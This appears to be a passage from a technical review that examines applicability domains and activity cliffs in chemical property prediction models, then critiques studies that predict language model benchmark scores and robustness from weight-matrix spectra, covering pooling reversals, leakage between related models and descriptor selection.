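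The interval contains the true value for at least 90% of new compounds on average, however poor the model, if the calibration and new compounds are exchangeable. In effect, this means they come in random order from the same source. A new chemical series breaks this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across compounds. If a fifth of the compounds are unfamiliar, intervals that cover 99% of the familiar ones and only 54% of the rest still cover 90% overall. Chemists can widen the intervals for difficult compounds by scaling them with the disagreement within an ensemble or with a second model that predicts the error, but this doesn't restore the guarantee for a new series.

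### Comparing the methods on the same data

Sahigara and colleagues compared ten ways of defining an applicability domain, using two neural networks that predict the bioconcentration factor, a measure of how strongly a chemical builds up in living things. Each network took five descriptors as input and was trained on 378 compounds. One test set of 95 compounds came from the same source as the training data, and another of 108 came from a different software package. The table gives results for the first network on the second test set. Q² is the external score called Q²F3 in the previous section, and the last column is the RMSE of the compounds excluded from the domain minus that of the compounds included, in logarithmic units.

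| Method | Compounds excluded, of 108 | Q² of the rest | Extra error of excluded compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domain | 0 | 0.616 | – |
| Bounding box | 2 | 0.678 | 1.798 |
| Bounding box on rotated axes | 3 | 0.688 | 1.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance, equivalent to leverage | 5 | 0.624 | 0.162 |
| Straight-line distance to the centre | 12 | 0.718 | 0.753 |
| Average distance to five nearest neighbours | 13 | 0.745 | 1.342 |
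| Convex hull | 31 | 0.721 | 0.368 |
| Density | 46 | 0.766 | 0.374 |

Of all the methods, density left the compounds with the most accurate predictions, but it excluded 43% of the test set. The nearest-neighbour rule did almost as well and excluded only 12%. With the second network, however, it raised Q² only from 0.633 to 0.656, while density raised it to 0.813. The bounding box, the crudest method, noticeably improved the score by removing two very bad predictions.

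The leverage equivalent did poorly. On the first test set, the six compounds it excluded had smaller errors than those it kept. This is not very surprising, since the networks are non-linear and the leverage formula comes from linear regression. Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no method is sufficient in all cases and recommended comparing several. Some exclusions were also unnecessary. For example, five of the ten methods placed one well-predicted compound outside the applicability domain.

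Their comparison left out ensembles, which Sushko and colleagues tested on the Ames test, a bacterial assay for chemicals that cause mutations. With 30 models, measures based on an ensemble did systematically better than the other distances, as summarized in *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* (Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto, 2018). The ensemble measures identified 30–60% of the molecules as ones that the models predicted about as accurately as one laboratory's Ames test reproduces another's, which is roughly 90% of the time. A company could then test only the other molecules in the laboratory.

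### How error grows with distance

*ToxLens* (2026), a system that predicts toxicity in a range of assays, sorted its test molecules into four equal groups by similarity to the nearest training molecule.

| Average over assays | Most distant quarter | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The relationship between AUC and similarity to the training compounds varied between assays. For one estrogen-receptor assay, AUC rose from 0.71 in the most distant group to 0.81, 0.95 and 0.96 in successively closer groups. For the Ames test it hardly changed, and some assays with few toxic compounds showed no steady trend. A similarity of 0.4 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed error, and a chemist has to measure the relationship again for each endpoint.

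More training data does not necessarily narrow the gap in error between familiar and unfamiliar molecules. *QT-Net* (2026) studied predictions of dipole moments, which describe how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread, and found that error rose with distance from the training set for every version of the model. With 160 training molecules, test molecules with at least three rare atoms had 1.3 to 1.4 times the error of molecules with none. With the full training set the ratio was 1.8 to 1.9, and on another group of molecules it reached 4.2. The extra data evidently helped more with common molecules than with rare ones.

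*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used a density measure for candidate materials and found that both the predictions and their uncertainty estimates became less reliable with distance from the training data. Error bars may therefore be least reliable for the most unusual candidates, which is a problem for a chemist who relies on them alone.

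In screening, where the aim is to pick a few promising molecules from a large collection, discarding molecules far from the training data can do little harm. Fechner, Jahn and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models*, ranked collections for three screening tasks, then dropped the half of the molecules with the lowest domain scores. The rankings improved considerably. The discarded half included some active molecules, but in most cases the model would have ranked them too low for anyone to test them.

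### Activity cliffs

All the distance methods assume that predictions are reliable for molecules close to the training data. Activity cliffs break this assumption because a molecule can be almost identical to a training compound and still have a very different activity.

*Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair of molecules that block factor Xa, an enzyme in blood clotting. They are identical except that one has a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) where the other has only a hydrogen. The hydroxyl group makes the molecule almost a thousand times more potent. Both measurements come from the same assay, so a difference between laboratories does not explain the gap. Such a small change can have this effect if it alters the molecule's three-dimensional shape or the way it binds to the target.

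Suppose the training set contains the weaker molecule and several similar molecules that are equally weak. A nearest-neighbour model would predict that the stronger molecule is weak too, an error of almost three logarithmic units. The molecule's similarity to the training set and the density of training data around it would both be high, and an ensemble's predictions might well agree. A 90% conformal interval could miss the true value and still meet its guarantee, because the guarantee allows one miss in ten.

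How common cliffs are depends on the definition. Dablander and colleagues used *matched molecular pairs*, which are two molecules that share a core and differ at one site, and counted a pair as a cliff if its activities differed at least a hundredfold. About 9% of their 21,292 factor Xa pairs were cliffs, compared with 1.3% of 35,484 pairs for the dopamine D2 receptor, a target of antipsychotic drugs.

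Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, built a benchmark called MoleculeACE that scores models separately on cliff compounds. They counted two molecules as a cliff if their similarity was at least 0.9 on any of three measures and their potency differed more than tenfold. They tested 24 methods on 30 drug targets. They split the data so that close relatives of the test compounds remained in the training set, so the benchmark measures failures inside the domain rather than the effect of distance. A software bug had mislabelled some pairs, so the figures here come from their *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"* (2023), which left the conclusions unchanged.

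Between 9% and 54% of the compounds for each target belonged to at least one cliff. The RMSE on these compounds ranged from 0.58 to 1.74 logarithmic units depending on the method and target, which means predictions were typically off by a factor of about 4 to 55. The RMSE on cliff compounds was up to 0.52 higher than the RMSE on all test compounds. This gap averaged only 0.08 for the best method on average, a support vector machine using fingerprints.

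That average understates the problem, because the overall figure includes the cliff compounds. If 40% of the compounds belong to cliffs and have an RMSE of 0.78, and the overall RMSE is 0.70, then the remaining compounds have an RMSE of 0.64, which is 0.14 lower than that of the cliff compounds.

Methods with a low overall error usually had a low error on cliffs too, with an average correlation of 0.91 between the two. The exceptions were mostly in small data sets, where methods with similar overall scores could differ widely on cliffs. Deep learning did worse than simpler methods using hand-designed descriptors. In *Activity Cliff Prediction* (2023), which used more than 400,000 matched pairs for 190 targets, ordinary fingerprints also outperformed the deep models at recognizing cliffs.

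Activity cliffs can be partly predicted before testing. In Dablander and colleagues' experiments, nine standard QSAR models missed most cliffs when neither compound's activity was known, but found substantially more when given the measured activity of one compound. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) trained a model to find the position on a molecule where small changes have unusually large effects. The model's first choice was right 53% of the time, compared with 27% by chance, but it could not predict which change to make at that position.

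Chemists can also look for cliffs among compounds they have already tested. Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto score each molecule by whether its nearest neighbours belong to its own activity class. One molecule in their data had 23 molecules of the opposite class closer to it than any of its own, and both algorithms they tried misclassified it. The score can identify parts of the training data where similarity predicts activity class poorly, but it cannot flag an untested compound because calculating it requires the compound's class.

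### Are the domains too narrow?

Some machine-learning researchers object that applicability domains mainly reflect weak algorithms. Variational AI, a company with its own prediction model, makes this argument in *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*. The usual similarity cut-offs exclude most of the drug-like molecules that chemists could make, including those they would most like to explore. Image classifiers, by contrast, are just as accurate on images whose pixels differ greatly from those of every training image as they are on closer matches. The company concludes that better algorithms and more data should allow molecular models to generalize in this way too.

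The complaint about cut-offs is partly justified. A domain based on proximity must leave out many compounds with new cores, as the odorant study points out, and the model would have predicted some of them well. The comparison with images is weaker. Two pictures of a cat can differ in almost every pixel, so pixel distance is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is. The standard test images also come from the same collection as the training images. High accuracy on them shows that pixel distance is the wrong measure, but not how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar images.

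In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models extrapolate in chemistry. For ten calculated properties, they held back the molecules with the most extreme values and trained 15 kinds of model on the others. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on the extreme molecules as on ordinary test molecules. Many models grouped the extreme molecules together but predicted values for them near the edge of the training range. Models that scored poorly on ordinary molecules reliably scored poorly on extreme ones too, but a good score on ordinary molecules did not guarantee a good score on extreme ones.

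Pretraining on large collections of molecules reduced the error on ordinary test molecules by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer, three models that read molecules as text. Their average error on extreme molecules hardly changed. When Antoniuk and colleagues instead pretrained a model on another calculated property, its predictions of extreme values improved if the two properties were strongly correlated and got worse if the correlation was below 0.35.

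Some models predicted extreme values about as well as ordinary ones for density, heat of formation, heat capacity and zero-point energy (the vibrational energy a molecule keeps at absolute zero). For four properties that depend on the arrangement of electrons, including the dipole moment, no model did well. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the models' inputs lack the necessary information about electrons.

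Molecular weight shows why extrapolation depends so much on the property being predicted. It is a sum of atomic weights, so a linear equation in the counts of each type of atom that is fitted to light molecules is also correct for heavy ones. A random forest fitted to the same data never predicts a weight above that of the heaviest training molecule. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) includes such a test, in which models must predict weights above 600 daltons from atom counts alone. Heat capacity and zero-point energy also grow roughly with the number of atoms, which may be why some models could extrapolate them, whereas potency against a protein follows no such simple rule.

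*BOOM* concerns extreme values, while *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) covers unfamiliar structures. It used 26 endpoints, mostly toxicity assays, and split the data in three ways. The hardest split kept whole regions of chemical space out of training. Classical methods such as random forests came first in 47.4% of 156 comparisons, pretrained models that read molecules as text in 28.8%, and graph neural networks in 21.8%. Sets of rules written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first in 1.9%.

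Classical methods were strongest on random splits, and the neural networks were more competitive on some of the harder splits, as the critics of narrow domains would expect. However, the main results use each neural network's best score on the held-out compounds at any point in training, and a chemist could not identify that point in advance. When Guo and Ding instead averaged the scores from the last three passes through the training data, the networks won less often. The pretrained models had at most 77 million parameters, so the study does not rule out gains from much larger ones.

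Other methods are designed to extrapolate. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) train a model to learn how differences between two molecules or materials relate to differences in a property. The model then applies such differences to known cases to predict values above the training range. They report that it predicts these values more accurately than conventional models do. The method still depends on differences like those in its training data, so its applicability domain is wider but still limited.

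*Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025) proposes a different way to measure that boundary. A network learns both to predict molecules' activity and to reconstruct the molecules, and those it reconstructs poorly count as unfamiliar. The researchers used this measure of unfamiliarity to choose molecules for laboratory tests against two kinases, a class of enzymes that many cancer drugs target. They found seven that were active at low micromolar concentrations and had little similarity to the training molecules. This shows that useful predictions are possible beyond the usual similarity cut-offs, but not how often predictions there are wrong.

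The acceptable error also depends on the purpose. A chemist screening for new drugs can tolerate many wrong predictions if a few lead to active compounds, but a regulator who accepts a prediction in place of a toxicity test can't. Testing some compounds outside a domain may be the most dependable way to widen it, if the measurements are affordable. In *BOOM*, adding a small number of extreme molecules to the training data (about 4% of the total) improved predictions of other extreme molecules for seven of eight properties.

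## Predicting benchmark scores from the weights of published models

Many published neural networks come with both their weights and their test scores. Researchers compute descriptors from the weights of a set of these models, fit a predictor of the scores to some of them, and try it on the rest. One popular kind of descriptor summarizes the eigenvalues of each weight matrix. The predictions are accurate for models with close relatives in the set, but researchers have not yet shown that they are accurate for other models.

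### Measuring the tail of a weight matrix

The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of the factors by which a weight matrix W stretches its input in different directions. If W triples its input in one direction and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged, WᵀW has eigenvalues 9 and 1.

Before training, the weights are random, and the eigenvalues of a large random matrix lie in a band with a sharp upper edge. Training pushes some of them far above it. In a histogram they form a long tail, which researchers approximate with a power law:

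ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α),

where ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues near λ and α is the *tail index*. If α is 2, eigenvalues near 10 are a hundred times rarer than eigenvalues near 1. If α is 4, they are ten thousand times rarer. A small α therefore means a heavy tail.

Zhang and colleagues estimate α with the *Hill estimator*. They sort the n eigenvalues from the smallest, λ₁, to the largest, λₙ, and compare each of the k largest with the next one down, λₙ₋ₖ:

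α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ), with i running from 1 to k.

For a matrix with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.8, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and k = 3, the logarithms of 8/1, 4/1 and 2/1 add up to 4.16, so α = 1 + 3/4.16, or about 1.72. If the three largest eigenvalues were 1.2, 1.5 and 2 instead, the sum would be 1.28 and α would be about 3.34. Multiplying every eigenvalue by ten changes neither result, because the ratios stay the same. The tail index thus describes the shape of the spectrum, while a *norm* describes its scale. The squared spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

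Zhang and colleagues always set k to half of n, so the upper half of the eigenvalues counts as the tail whether or not a power law fits it. Other researchers use a program to find the starting point for the tail that gives the best fit, which can produce a different α for the same matrix.

### Ranking models without data

Two studies from early 2020 found that a network's weights alone can indicate much about its accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple statistics of the weights to rank small image classifiers by accuracy, with an R² above 0.98, and released a collection of 120,000 of them. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) examined hundreds of published models that other people had trained, mostly for images. They used a theory drawn from statistical physics, which predicts that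 a network whose weight matrices have heavier-tailed spectra has picked up correlations in its training data at many scales and so will do better on new data.

Martin and colleagues' main descriptor is the *weighted tail index*, which multiplies each matrix's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results. Across 19 ResNets, a family of image classifiers, it correlated with the error rate at an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the spectral norm. Across six models of an older design, VGG, the spectral norm did better, with 0.98 against 0.92. All their descriptors ranked four DenseNets perfectly, but a random ordering of four models is correct one time in 24. In each design the deepest network was also the most accurate, and they do not report how well the number of layers alone would have predicted the error rate.

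The weighted index gave uneven results for other designs, with an R² of 0.97 for one group of ImageNet classifiers, 0.27 for a larger set of VGG models and 0.08 for ResNets trained to recognize bird species. The researchers report that their summary averages cover only designs with at least five models and a correlation in the expected direction. They removed two models as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped one series because it showed no trend with the norms. The averages therefore overstate how well the descriptors would predict scores for a design that had not already been checked.

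The weighted index also misranked two early OpenAI language models. GPT2-small has the same number of layers as the original GPT but was trained on more and better data. A lower index is supposed to mean a better model, yet the index was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Some of GPT's matrices had unusually small norms, which lowered its index. The plain average of α ranked the two models correctly, but someone who did not already know which was better would have had to choose which measure to trust. Martin and colleagues recommend examining shape and scale separately in such cases, and advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

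### When pooling reverses the trend

A year later, two of the three researchers found a more systematic version of this problem, a *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose three shallow networks have tail indices of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 and accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%. Three deep networks have indices of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 and accuracies of 94%, 93% and 92%. At each depth, accuracy falls as the index rises. But a line fitted to all six networks slopes upward, because the deep networks have both higher indices and higher accuracies.

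Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern among about 150 image classifiers from a competition to predict how well networks generalize. The organizers had trained networks of several depths, varying settings such as the batch size at each depth. In one of the two tasks, with 54 networks, the average tail index fell as accuracy rose at each depth, as the theory predicts, but rose with accuracy when all depths were pooled. The spectral norm rose with accuracy at each depth but fell as accuracy rose in the pooled data. Some of the trends among networks of the same depth were weak. In the other task, with 96 networks, pooling did not reverse either trend.

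Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale reflects large differences in architecture, such as depth, while shape reflects the effects of training settings. The weighted tail index combines the two and did not show the reversal. This combination may explain why the index had worked across models of different depths, though the same index gave the wrong result for GPT and GPT2-small.

Because of this reversal, a developer who fitted a line to the pooled networks and used the descriptor to choose between two training runs of the same depth would tend to pick the worse one. A correlation across a varied collection of models may not hold among similar ones.

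### Predicting the scores of 499 language models

Zhang and colleagues applied the tail index to a much larger collection of 499 open language models from a public leaderboard. The models had 19 million to 70 billion parameters and came mainly from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Pythia families. For each of the seven types of weight matrix, they computed the rank correlation between two models' tail indices from the first block to the last, then averaged the seven correlations to get the similarity S. To predict a model's benchmark score, they averaged the scores of the three most similar models, giving each a weight of 1/(1 − S), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero.

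If the three neighbours have similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 and MMLU scores of 60, 62 and 50, their weights are 100, 50 and 10. The predicted score is (6,000 + 3,100 + 500)/160 = 60.

Zhang and colleagues split the collection at random 100 times into 249 models with known scores and 250 to predict. They compared their method with two others that use activations. Their version of EmbedLLM runs each model on a fixed set of prompts and records the last layer's activations at the final token. LLMDNA condenses a model's responses to 100 random samples into a single table of numbers. These are the average errors, in benchmark points:

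| Benchmark | Weight spectra | EmbedLLM | LLMDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 1.95 | 3.14 | 6.78 |
| ARC (science questions) | 2.27 | 1.61 | 7.12 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.25 | 3.50 | 11.65 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 2.99 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

An error of 1.95 points is small for a collection whose MMLU scores range from 23 to about 71. The method is also fast, taking 337 seconds on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 2,633 seconds for EmbedLLM and 5,393 for LLMDNA.

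Part of the difference may come from the fitting method, however, because Zhang and colleagues predicted scores from the spectra with nearest neighbours and from the activations with linear regression. They also report that the predicted ranking correlated significantly with the true one in all 100 splits, but with 250 test models even a weak correlation is significant. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of about 0.08 is enough for significance, which means getting 54% of pairs right. LLMDNA's ranking also correlated significantly in all 100 splits, even on HellaSwag, where its average error was almost 12 points.

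### Relatives on both sides of the split

The more serious problem is that the same table of tail indices can be used to identify a model's family almost perfectly. In a separate test on 128 models derived from eight base models, Zhang and colleagues matched 126 of them (98.44%) to the right base.

After a random split, recognizing a model's family can therefore be enough for a low error. A model with nine siblings (other models with the same base) has at least three of them in the half with known scores about 91% of the time. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b had similarities to it of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B. A sibling at 0.99 gets a weight of 100 and a model at 0.66 gets a weight of about 3, so one sibling among the three neighbours can determine the prediction almost entirely. If most fine-tuned models score within a few points of their base, the error will be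 small even if the spectra contain no information about ability beyond ancestry.

Researchers call this *leakage*, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the predictor through related examples in the training data. Without leakage, Almendra and Falcao's models scored a third lower than they had on random test compounds. It is unknown how large the loss would be here, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of reading a model's base from its documentation and predicting the average score of other models built on that base.

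They did check whether the spectra can distinguish between models in the same family. They selected models fine-tuned from Llama-13b and Llama-2-13b that had gained more than five points over their base, and predicted their scores on the four benchmarks. The rank correlation was significant in seven of the eight combinations of family and benchmark. For the Llama-13b family, the average error was 1.55 points on MMLU and 1.94 on TruthfulQA. Seven significant results out of eight are unlikely to occur by chance, and always predicting the base model's score would produce none, so the spectra reflect more than the choice of base model.

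The method could still be detecting a finer kind of ancestry. Zhang and colleagues found that descendants of Llama-2 fall into groups according to their later training, with programming models derived from CodeLlama in one group and instruction-tuned models in another. A model's nearest neighbours within a family may therefore share its fine-tuning data or even be earlier versions of it. The study reports significance levels for the within-family check but not the size of the correlations, so it is unclear how well the method ranks models in the same family. The check failed only for MMLU in the Llama-2-13b family (p = 0.83), although the method did best on MMLU in the main test.

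Splitting the models by family would help to separate the explanations. The researcher would hold out every descendant of one base model, predict their scores from the other families, and repeat this for each family. If the error stayed near two points, the spectra would carry information about ability that applies across families. If the error rose to that of guessing the average score, the original result would have come from recognizing related models. Within a family, the researcher could hold out whole branches and predict each model's gain over its base instead of its total score. These splits correspond to the chemists' scaffold splits, although Zhang and colleagues do not make that comparison.

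The random split is reasonable for someone who maintains a catalogue of open models. They will mostly see new versions of familiar bases, so having relatives in the reference set helps, and a split by family would give too pessimistic an estimate. A split by family is the right test for a developer who wants to know how well the method would predict the scores of a newly pretrained model with no published relatives. With only a few major families in the collection, that estimate would be much less certain than the figure of 499 suggests.

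Even for familiar bases, a high similarity does not guarantee a similar score. To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, with a standard deviation twice that of the weights themselves, and the similarity to the original was still 0.96. They do not report how the noisy model scored, but that much noise would very probably ruin it, and the predictor would still place it next to the intact original. Removing 70% of the weights did lower the similarity, to 0.40.

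### A different descriptor for each kind of model

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, addressed the problem of pooling by choosing a separate descriptor for each group of models. They tried to predict how much accuracy is lost under *distribution shift*, when new data differ from the data used for fitting. To measure this loss, they kept the network's weights fixed, trained a simple linear classifier on its activations with one data set, and tested the classifier on another. The second data set was photographs with heavy noise for image models and, for many of the text models, sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models.

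A smaller drop in performance between the two data sets counts as greater robustness. This measure is hard to interpret because a model that performs no better than chance on both data sets shows no drop and would seem perfectly robust. Some of the apparent fragility of good models may reflect their higher starting performance.

In a comparison across several kinds of model, the average log Frobenius norm of the weight matrices predicted loss better than model size did. Kendall's τ was 0.327 for the norm and 0.068 for the log of the parameter count, which means they ordered about 66% and 53% of pairs of models correctly. The weights therefore contain some information about loss that size does not, but not enough to choose reliably between two models. These figures probably come from a subset of the study's 116 models, since the best single descriptor for all 116 had a rank correlation of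 only 0.245.

Bae and colleagues then divided the 116 models into 15 groups, called cells, by architecture, training strategy and, in some cases, kind of data, such as text or proteins. When they chose one descriptor for each cell, the average absolute correlation rose to 0.824. Half of the cells are enough to show how much the chosen descriptor varies. A positive correlation means that a higher descriptor value goes with a larger loss of accuracy. *Stable rank*, which is related to effective rank, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest one.

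| Models in the cell | Number | Chosen descriptor | Its correlation with the loss | Correlation for parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-Neo (text) | 16 | Average log norm | +0.71 | +0.58 |
| BERT and relatives (text) | 10 | Average stable rank | +0.81 | +0.30 |
| ESM and relatives (proteins) | 11 | Average stable rank | −0.89 | +0.15 |
| CLIP and SigLIP (images) | 6 | Resemblance to a random matrix's spectrum | +0.75 | −0.87 |
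| Supervised vision transformers | 7 | Resemblance to a random matrix's spectrum | +0.71 | −0.95 |
| Convolutional networks (images) | 7 | Variation in stable rank between layers | −0.83 | −0.92 |
| Mamba (text) | 5 | Spread of tail indices across layers | +0.80 | +1.00 |
| RWKV (text) | 5 | Variation in log norm between layers | −1.00 | +1.00 |

Average stable rank correlates with benchmark scores in opposite directions for BERT and for protein models with a similar architecture and training objective. If such reversals are real, pooling the cells would hide useful information, as in the deep learning contest. But a researcher who can choose both the descriptor and its sign for a handful of models will also find strong correlations by chance.

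A descriptor unrelated to robustness can rank five models in 120 possible orders, and 16 of these give a rank correlation with robustness of at least 0.8, positive or negative, a chance of 13%. With ten such descriptors, independent of one another, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is 1 − (104/120)¹⁰, or about 76%. The real candidates overlap, which lowers the figure, and Bae and colleagues say they used theory to narrow the choice and did not always take the highest correlation. Still, four of their 15 cells have only five models, and they acknowledge that their p-values do not correct for selecting each cell's descriptor and sign on the same results.

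High correlations are also easier to find in smaller groups, so some of the rise from 0.245 to 0.824 would occur even if the groups were meaningless. Shuffling the robustness results within each cell and repeating the whole selection, as Kubinyi did with the Selwood data, would show how much of the rise this effect explains.

Bae and colleagues report a "leave-one-out" correlation. They remove each model in turn, compute the rank correlation among the others and take the median. This checks whether one model is responsible for the correlation, but it doesn't predict the score of the model left out, as a reader who knows the chemists' use of the term might expect it to.

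The results also depend on which models are included. Bae and colleagues excluded DistilBERT, two small ESM-2 protein models and a genome model at least partly because they broke the pattern in their cells. For the protein cell, they also report that average stable rank had a correlation of +0.75 with an earlier list of models, instead of −0.89. Because the sign changed with the list, the correlation is a poor basis for judging a new protein model.

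Their theory doesn't reliably predict the sign of the correlation either. For models that predict the next token, they derive that more variation in norm between layers should go with a larger loss of accuracy. The correlation was +0.82 among the protein models of this type but −0.74 among the 16 text models. They describe the negative result as the wrong direction, and for the text models they used the average norm instead.

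### Counting correlations with the wrong sign

Bae and colleagues report that their descriptor matches or beats parameter count in 13 of the 15 cells. That total includes two cells where parameter count has the stronger correlation. For CLIP and SigLIP, the correlation is −0.87 for parameter count and +0.75 for the chosen descriptor. For supervised vision transformers, the figures are −0.95 and +0.71. They count the descriptor as the winner in both cells because larger models lost less accuracy, the opposite of the direction they had specified.

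A negative correlation predicts as well as a positive one if the sign is known in advance. "Larger vision models are more robust" is a usable rule, and Bae and colleagues accept negative signs for their own descriptors in four cells. If only the size of the correlation counts, their descriptor does better than parameter count in nine cells, equally well in two and worse in four. Its average is still higher, at 0.824 against 0.686, but they chose the descriptor separately for each cell, while parameter count is the same descriptor in every cell. When they used one spectral descriptor in all 15 cells, the best average was 0.724, and even that figure ignores the sign.

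Penalizing wrong signs can be justified. If theory fixes the direction before anyone sees the results, a strong correlation in the other direction refutes the prediction and shouldn't count as a success. But the penalty must then apply to every descriptor, and the direction can't come from the models used for scoring. A researcher who learns the sign from the data can test it only on new models.

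Bae and colleagues also predicted results for new models, which is better evidence than the correlations within cells. They recorded a descriptor and a direction before testing 11 models of brain recordings (EEG), two AMPLIFY protein models and two Evo2 genome models, and report that the direction was right each time. A guess would have an even chance of being right for each pair. The EEG result is stronger evidence, with a correlation of +0.82, but the 11 models do not include LUNA-base, which contradicted the prediction. Bae and colleagues suggest that LUNA-base behaved differently because it had much more training data.

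In the AMPLIFY test, average stable rank put the two models in the right order, but the recorded forecast wrongly classed the larger model as fragile. A calibration based on the ESM-2 protein models implied that it would lose about 53 points of accuracy. It lost 13, less than any other model in the combined set. Bae and colleagues attribute the error to differences in architecture between AMPLIFY and ESM-2, and three other choices of reference models did not correct it. They have since added both AMPLIFY models to the protein cell, so these two can no longer serve as an independent test.

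## What controlled sets of trained networks show

Published models differ in size, data, training settings and post-training, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences a descriptor reflects. Suppose developers who train with large batches also tend to have better data. A descriptor that depends only on batch size would then correlate with benchmark scores, even though the data is what makes the models better. Researchers can test for this by training networks themselves and changing one setting at a time. If they change only the batch size, and the descriptor rises while performance stays the same or gets worse, the descriptor reflects batch size rather than ability.

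### Generalization measures, 2019–2020

In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, systematically varying common training settings. They tested over 40 measures that researchers had proposed as predictors of *generalization*, a network's ability to do as well on new data as on its training data. They compared networks that differed in a single setting, computed Kendall's τ for each setting, and averaged the results. Many measures based on weight norms did poorly, and some ranked networks in the wrong order. Measures of *sharpness*, which describe how quickly a network's error rises when its weights change slightly, did best.

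Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that averages can hide failures. Suppose a measure ranks networks perfectly when any of six settings changes and exactly backwards when a seventh does. Its average τ is high, at 5/7 or about 0.71, yet a developer tuning the seventh setting would pick the worse network every time. Dziugaite and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a measure by its performance in its worst settings, and by that standard none of the measures was reliable.

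### Effective rank in 108 language models

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, did a similar experiment with language models. They trained 108 small models, 18 at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters (excluding embeddings). The models used the design of OLMo, an open language model, and were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The team varied the batch size, the weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero during training), the learning rate (the size of each training step), how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the amount of training text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The published list of settings includes the same baseline in all five series, so there may be only 14 different recipes at each size.

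Their main descriptor comes from the *unembedding matrix*, the last matrix in a language model, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Earlier studies of the Pythia models had linked poor performance to a low effective rank in this matrix. *Effective rank* measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ that add up to 1, and the effective rank is

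R = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

If a matrix has four singular values of 1, each share is 0.25 and R is 4. With values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and R falls to about 2.56. With values of 97, 1, 1 and 1, R is about 1.18. Kulkarni and colleagues divide R by its largest possible value, which gives 100%, 64% and 30% for these three matrices. Like the tail index, effective rank describes the shape of the spectrum, not its scale. It also ignores what the directions represent, so a matrix of random numbers can have a high effective rank without encoding anything useful.

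Across all 108 models, a higher effective rank went with a lower *loss*, the error in predicting the next token, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But models of the same size and nearly the same loss had very different effective ranks. These ranged from 40% to 80% among 28-million-parameter models with a loss of about 5, and from 10% to 80% among 4-million-parameter models with a loss of about 6.5.

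The table shows what happened to the correlation when Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings. The last column is the change in cross-validated R² when they added effective rank to a prediction from model size, computation and number of tokens. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

| Outcome | Correlation with effective rank | After controlling for settings | Change in R² |
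|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | −0.70 | −0.13 | −0.003 |
| Loss on programming code from another collection | −0.67 | −0.13 | −0.004 |
| Loss on the Pile after quantization | −0.69 | −0.21 | +0.006 |
| Loss on mathematical text after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | −0.002 |
| Loss on the Pile after the same fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 | 0.000 |

Most of the correlation disappears, and only the figure for quantization remains statistically significant. The paper gives the correlation with loss on the Pile as −0.13 in one place and −0.26 in another, but both are weak. Someone who already knew a model's size and amount of training would have learned almost nothing more from its effective rank.

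Loss on the Pile predicted loss on shifted data better than effective rank did. Models with a lower loss on the Pile almost always had a lower loss on code from another collection, and the relationship was nearly linear. Neither measure reliably predicted how well a model would learn Python code through fine-tuning.

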